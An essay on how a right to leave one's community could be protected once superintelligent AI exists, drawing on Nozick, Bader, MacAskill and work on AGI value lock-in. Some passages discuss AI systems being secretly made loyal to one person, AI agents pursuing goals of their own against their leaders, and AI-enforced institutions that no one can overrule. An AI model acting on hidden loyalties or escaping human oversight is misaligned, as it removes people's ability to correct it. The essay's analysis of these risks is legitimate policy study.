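Governments that disable a community's dangerous machines must still let its members move away. But a government with far better AI than anyone else could ignore this duty, since nobody could make it comply. The problem would be worst under superintelligent AI, which would greatly exceed the best human experts in every field. No such AI exists yet. Many of the arguments about leaving a system it runs go back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

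### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick defended a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. He worried that this might seem too dull to fight for, so he compared it with the ideal societies of utopian writers. He took a utopia to be the best imaginable world for everyone in it, and used a thought experiment to work out what that would require. Suppose you could create any world you liked, including its people, but those people could also create worlds and leave yours to live in them. If you made yourself emperor and everyone else your servant, your servants would imagine a better world and move there. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world they would rather live in.

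In this fantasy, worlds compete for members much as firms compete for workers. If one world offered you less than its other members gained from your presence, a second could offer slightly more and still benefit. People would therefore receive roughly what they contributed, unless everyone in a world agreed to share differently. This is less comforting if AI does nearly all the work, because someone who adds nothing would attract few offers. Nozick's partial answer is that living among other people can benefit someone greatly while taking almost nothing from the others.

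People also want different lives. Nozick asks the reader to imagine Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, among others, all living in any one utopia ever described. The closest real-world equivalent of his fantasy is what he calls the framework, a society of many communities that people may leave, and may join if the members admit them. A community can be as strict as it likes, but it may not conquer its neighbours. Nozick thought the minimal state was this framework.

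Nozick recognised that the real world differs from the one he imagined. We can't create the companions we want, communities get in each other's way, moving costs money, and some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Ralf Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that a state that helped people with the cost of moving might bring them closer to utopia than one that only kept the peace, so Nozick's argument may support a larger state than he wanted.

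Bader also finds a conflict over contracts. Under Nozick's theory of rights, a community could hold someone to a promise to stay for twenty years, but the framework argument implies that they should be free to go as soon as they would rather live elsewhere. A more serious weakness of the framework argument is that stability depends only on what the present inhabitants want, so a ruler could achieve it by killing everyone who was discontented or brainwashing them until they were content. Nozick excluded brainwashing from his thought experiment by forbidding people to imagine inhabitants who were bound to prefer the world made for them. In reality, someone would have to enforce that rule, and superintelligent AI might make it very easy to break.

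### Pluralism after superintelligence

The 2026 survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, published on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, sorts hopeful visions of the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) into five main groups. It uses AGI to mean AI that has reshaped the economy and society. The visions it calls liberal pluralist are the closest to Nozick's. In these visions, no person, group or AI may impose its values on others, even if it is wise and sure that it is right. The ability to leave is supposed to enforce this rule by preventing anyone from being trapped in a utopia.

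The philosopher William MacAskill has a different reason for keeping many ways of life going. His *Better Futures* (2025) describes "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Extinction would be very unlikely, many futures would remain open, and many moral views could flourish. In a viatopia, people should be able to found and join unusual communities because we don't yet know which ways of life are best. That reason would weaken if society ever found out. Liberal pluralism protects permanent dissenters better, because liberal pluralists think domination is wrong even when the ruler has the right answer, and so would still let people leave.

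Goldstein and Salib worry that aiming for viatopia could favour a coup. In a later essay, MacAskill defined viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose a small, well-meaning group that seized power had a 20% chance of reaching that halfway mark and would otherwise achieve nothing, while democracy was certain to reach 45% of the best future's value. The coup would have an expected value of only 10%, but it would be the only route to a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option MacAskill's view recommends. Someone could value viatopia without caring only about the threshold, but the example shows that a commitment to keeping options open doesn't by itself include a commitment to letting people leave.

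In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Max Ramsahoye (2026) argues that how a world of many communities could go wrong depends on their cultural integrity and permeability. Cultural integrity is how well communities pass on their values to children and newcomers, and permeability is how easily people and ideas cross their borders.

| | Borders are hard to cross | Borders are easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
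| Communities keep their values | Closed enclaves trap their members | People can move among many distinct communities |
| Communities lose their values | Culture stagnates everywhere | One culture replaces the others |

Only the top right-hand outcome resembles Nozick's framework, and it may be hard to maintain. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote part of the article, calls this difficulty the symmetry problem. A community that fears being absorbed can close its borders and filter what its members read, but this also traps them and hides the alternatives from them. If it removes these defences, a more persuasive culture may take over. Aggarwal thinks a middle course requires selective defences, and leaves open whether they are possible.

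One selective defence would be a filter that each resident could switch off for herself. It would protect her from unwanted persuasion without letting the community's leaders decide what she may hear. The filter would help little against another danger Ramsahoye describes, in which AI gradually changes people's values and they experience every step as their own choice.

Ramsahoye also argues that people dissatisfied with every existing society need a way to found new ones. By that standard, he finds today's world closer to the closed enclaves than to the framework, because immigration laws restrict movement and existing states own most of the land.

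### The guarantor nobody can leave

To enforce a right to leave, someone has to be able to overrule whoever blocks the exit. If a town locks its gates, the state can open them, but if the state closes its borders, only something stronger than the state can help. At the top there must be a guarantor that nobody can overrule. It would also have to reach everywhere, because a ruler could hold people captive anywhere beyond its reach, and so nobody could leave the guarantor itself.

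The survey notes that classical liberals accepted a similar arrangement, with the state as the final enforcer. But there are many states, so a citizen can hope to move to another, and state officials are no more intelligent than the people they govern. A guarantor able to overrule any superintelligent AI would have no rival, so its subjects would have nowhere else to go, and they might not understand what it was doing.

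Bader points out that people in Nozick's framework choose their community but not the framework. Someone who wants the whole world to share her religion may live among fellow believers but may not convert anyone else by force, so she must live under a rule she rejects. Bader defends this by arguing that everyone could in principle have the community they want, whereas two people who each want a different world religion can't both succeed. This is a good reason to confine the guarantor to a few tasks, such as releasing people who want to leave and stopping communities from attacking each other, but it doesn't explain what would keep the guarantor to those tasks.

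Kukathas would rather do without such a guarantor. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, an essay on a libertarian website, he thinks that Nozick's utopia is achievable only outside the state, and that Nozick was wrong to reject anarchy. Nozick argued, however, that anarchy would not last. He imagined people without a state paying private agencies to protect them. When the clients of two agencies quarrel, the agencies either fight or agree on a judge. If one agency usually wins, the other's clients switch to it because their own agency protects them poorly. Eventually one agency, or one system of courts, dominates each territory.

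AI could make this happen faster and over a larger area if a small lead in AI helped an agency extend that lead. If people refused to create a guarantor, the strongest agency might then take the role without any rules.

### Four ways to restrain a guarantor

One approach is to divide the guarantor's powers among several bodies. Suppose there are three, any two can overrule the third, and each has a 10% chance of falling under the control of a would-be tyrant in any century. A single guarantor would have a 10% chance of failing, but the chance that at least two of three independent bodies fail is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If all three relied on the same AI model, though, a person who found a way to control it could capture them together, and the risk would return to about 10%. Even a 2.8% risk per century adds up to about 25% over a thousand years, assuming the bodies recover their independence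 at the start of each century.

Several states with their own powerful AI could instead sign a treaty to let people leave and to admit those who leave other member states. If one closed its borders, the others could act against it together. The treaty would fail if one state's AI drew so far ahead that the others could no longer threaten that state. It would also be unreliable if the member states shared an interest in stopping people from leaving, because they could work together to keep them in. Hungary agreed in 1969 not to let East Germans travel on to the West, and large numbers of them could cross freely into Austria only after Hungary suspended the agreement in September 1989.

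A third possibility is to train every AI system, including rulers' own, to refuse to hold anyone who wants to leave. These systems would then restrain a ruler as soldiers sometimes do when they refuse to shoot. But the training might fail in an unfamiliar situation, or someone might secretly make the systems loyal to one person instead. The systems would also have to decide hard cases, such as a father leaving with a child or a murder suspect boarding a ship, and they might make the same mistake at every border.

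People would struggle to know in advance whether the machines would keep the rule. The survey describes a similar dilemma in bargaining with a superintelligent AI. If people can't read its mind, they have little reason to trust its promises, and if they can, they could probably build an AI that shared their aims and needed no bargain. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might clash with the leaders who use them. That clash could weaken a tyrant, but the agents would not necessarily sympathize with people who want to leave.

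The last approach is the kind of defensive technology that Buterin wants. If a community could protect itself cheaply, it would depend less on a guarantor, at least once it had left. The survey calls liberal pluralism the most appealing vision and expresses hope that defensive technology will make it stable, but leaves open giving up on it if the technology does not arrive in time. Even if it did arrive, it could fail the people inside. Defenses that keep an empire out would also stop outsiders from rescuing followers who want to escape a cult leader, which would create Ramsahoye's world of closed enclaves.

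Defensive technology therefore helps groups that have already left more than it helps individuals trying to leave a group. Those individuals need someone who can get through the group's defenses. Several states with independently built AI could do this if they were required to act together, so that no single state could use the same power for conquest. This combination seems safer than any one of the four, but it still depends on no state getting far ahead of the others.

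### Could AI fix a ruler's goals for millions of years?

If the guarantor of the right to leave were captured, it might not eventually weaken, as every empire so far has done. Dictators die, and their successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of change. One set of values or rulers could then become fixed for a very long time, which is called value lock-in.

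They first argue that digital systems could preserve a detailed record of the founders' goals, or even a working copy of a mind that understood those goals, and consult it whenever a new question came up. A written constitution, by contrast, changes in effect because each generation of judges reads it differently. Computers can also repair damage by comparing copies. Suppose nine copies exist, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption in a year, and the system restores all nine to the majority version every year. A corrupted version could become the majority only if at least five copies failed in the same way in the same year. The chance of five failures is about 126 × 0.001⁵, or roughly one in eight trillion a year. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, and comparing copies offers no protection against a flaw that all nine share.

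The next step is to have AI systems carry out these goals, and to check each new system against the preserved record before it starts work. Such an institution would have no ageing leaders or disloyal staff. It could still lose a war, but Finnveden and his co-authors argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years or longer. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* tentatively considers AGI-enforced institutions fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, along with other sources of lasting change such as immortal beings and space settlement.

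Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument depends on there being a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent one. They see no obvious reason why many rival groups in a democracy would permanently hand over that much power, when contracts and ordinary laws already let them make binding deals of various lengths. They think lock-in depends mainly on politics rather than on what AI can do.

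They are right that durable storage does not give anyone power over the world. But the historical record is only modestly reassuring, because nobody has yet had an army that needed no human soldiers. They also assume that AGI emerges in liberal democracies and that no country or company gets far enough ahead to ignore the rest.

Their reply also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants the right to leave enforced everywhere. A guarantor able to do that would itself be very close to a dominant institution, and it could trap everyone if it went wrong. If liberal politics prevents dominant institutions, it probably prevents a world guarantor as well, and some people will then live under rulers whom nobody can force to release them.

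Goldstein and Salib add that value lock-in might matter less than people fear, because markets can serve people well even if nobody's values improve. But markets serve people who have money and are free to trade. If the locked-in values included a ban on leaving, a growing economy would not help someone who wanted to leave.

The right to leave might itself be worth locking in. The survey's writer accepts that a permanent rule against imposing values is a kind of imposition, but would choose it over any other because it keeps the most options open. Even a good rule about leaving may contain mistakes, for example about when a child may decide for herself. A rule that people could change only with very broad agreement, as with most constitutions, would therefore be safer than a permanent one.

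### Space as somewhere to go

If existing states own the land on Earth, people who want to leave could look to space, but under current law a settlement on Mars would still answer to a government on Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it makes them responsible for supervising their private missions and leaves a spacecraft and its crew under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it.

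The first to reach space may also take most of its resources. MacAskill fears that a few countries or companies could seize them and keep them indefinitely, a rule he calls "seizers keepers". Goldstein and Salib are less worried, because owners can sell and governments can break up monopolies. Rockefeller's early lead in oil, for example, did not leave Standard Oil in control of today's market. They think dividing resources into medium-sized private holdings usually works better than common ownership, even if the holdings go to whoever arrives first.

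Trade would probably move resources to people who could pay for them, but many leavers could not. The owner of those resources might also be the ruler they wanted to escape, who would have a reason not to sell. Reserving some sites for later settlers would address both problems better than the market would, and it would be cheapest before anyone had claimed the sites.

Reaching another star would be much harder than finding a site. The nearest, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, about 150 times faster than any spacecraft so far, would take 42 years. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to that speed takes at least 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly three quarters of the energy the world now uses in a year. Slowing it down on arrival would take more energy. Unless the leavers had become extremely rich, they would need help on this scale from the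 system they were leaving.

They could hardly change their minds either. Someone who left at 30 would arrive at 72 and, if she turned back at once, get home at 114. The survey notes that the destination might also have become unfamiliar by the time she reached it. Children born on the way would never have agreed to go. Longer lives or faster ships would ease these problems, but for people with ordinary lifespans the journey would be irreversible. Prospective travelers should at least be able to spend several years in a similar settlement near Earth first.

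Distance would protect settlers from their old rulers, but it would also keep rescuers away. Suppose the leader of a colony 100 light-years away began to imprison people who wanted to leave. A call for help would take 100 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need another 1,000 years to arrive. A distant colony therefore needs its own guarantor of the right to leave, in place from the start. Because the universe is expanding, very distant galaxies will eventually lose contact with one another, and after that nobody could travel between them.

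Many people who leave would not want a galaxy. Stratified utopia, one proposal in the survey, would leave Earth and its surroundings to people who care about families and sacred places, and give remote galaxies to those who want to fill the universe with as much of something good as possible. Each side could then get nearly everything it wants. But if two groups want to live in the same valley on Earth, empty space elsewhere does not settle which of them should go.

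### When small cultures disappear without force

A community can also vanish because its members are free to leave. Suppose a village of 1,000 needs at least 300 residents to support its school and clinic. If its population falls by 3% a year as people move away, it will drop below 300 in about 40 years. The people who wanted to stay will then lose their village, even though nobody forced anyone to leave.

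Bader uses a similar case to show that simply adding up everyone's satisfaction could justify forcing one person to stay. If a community would fail without her, keeping her there might let many others live as they wish. A right to leave exists to rule out this reasoning. The state could instead pay for the school or let the village share a clinic with its neighbours, and neither would make the woman responsible for keeping the village going.

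Economic competition could have the same effect more slowly. Suppose a community holds 10% of a region's wealth, and its wealth grows by 1% a year because it avoids AI, while its neighbours' wealth grows by 3%. After 200 years the community will be seven times richer, but its share will have fallen to about 0.2%. It could still afford more food and medicine than its founders could. But if its neighbours wanted its land, they could easily outbid it, and a property tax based on market prices might force it to sell. The community would be safer if a trust owned the land and the government taxed it according to its present use.

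However, a small culture can grow beside a far richer one. Because the Amish have large families, their numbers have roughly doubled every twenty years, even though some of their young people leave. A culture that grows fast enough could eventually crowd out the others.

According to the survey, liberal pluralists would accept a single world culture if everyone freely chose it, but not if competitive pressure left people no real choice. These two cases are hard to tell apart. For example, parents may stop speaking a minority language to their children because every good job requires a different language. They choose freely in one sense, but the language may die even if most of its speakers would have liked to keep it.

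Ramsahoye proposes containing cultures that try to spread everywhere, and excluding or even eliminating them if defences against their ideas fail. This would give a guarantor alarming power over what people believe. It is safer to use Nozick's distinction between missionaries, who persuade, and imperialists, who use force. A guarantor that stopped only the imperialists would let some small cultures disappear, but it would not have to judge which beliefs were too attractive.

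### Minds that a host can copy

Some future inhabitants might be digital minds, either AI systems with experiences of their own or software copies of human brains. Whether software can have experiences is disputed, but suppose some of it can. A digital mind could travel between stars as a radio signal if someone at the other end had built a machine to receive and run it. But wherever it lived, it would depend completely on whoever controlled the computer it ran on.

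A digital mind leaves by having another host run a copy of it, but the first host may keep the original. One version would then be free while the other remained captive, and deleting the captive version might amount to killing it. The old host should therefore stop the original before the new copy starts and hand over every backup. Proving that no hidden backup remained would be very hard, so the guarantor of the right to leave would need wide powers to search other people's computers.

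A host could also pause a mind who was about to ask to leave. She wouldn't notice, even if the pause lasted a century, and she couldn't complain while paused, so a right that depended on her asking would be useless. The guarantor would have to keep a register of minds, check that they were running, and regularly ask each one in private whether she wanted to leave.

Editing is the hardest case. The survey points out that someone could design digital minds never to want to leave, however badly their lives were going. Nozick excluded this from his thought experiment by stipulating that nobody could create people they knew would most want to live in their creator's world. Applied strictly to real designers, that rule would forbid too much, including an AI that simply enjoyed its work. A better rule would require that a mind still be capable of wanting to leave if its host mistreated it. To enforce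 even this, the guarantor would have to inspect how people design minds and decide which designs are acceptable, which is a much larger role than making sure that those who want to leave can.

A digital mind who was free to leave would still need another computer to run on. Without one she would stop running, much like Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by jumping into the ocean. The guarantor could give every mind a minimum amount of compute, but a host could then make a million copies of one obedient mind and collect a million allowances. Goldstein and Salib see the same danger in elections, where whoever could buy the most compute might get the most votes. They suggest capping the total share of votes that AIs hold or limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. The guarantor could similarly cap allowances by making all the copies of a mind share one. That would stop the fraud, but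 each of the million copies would then have only a millionth of the compute she needed to leave, even though she had never asked to exist.
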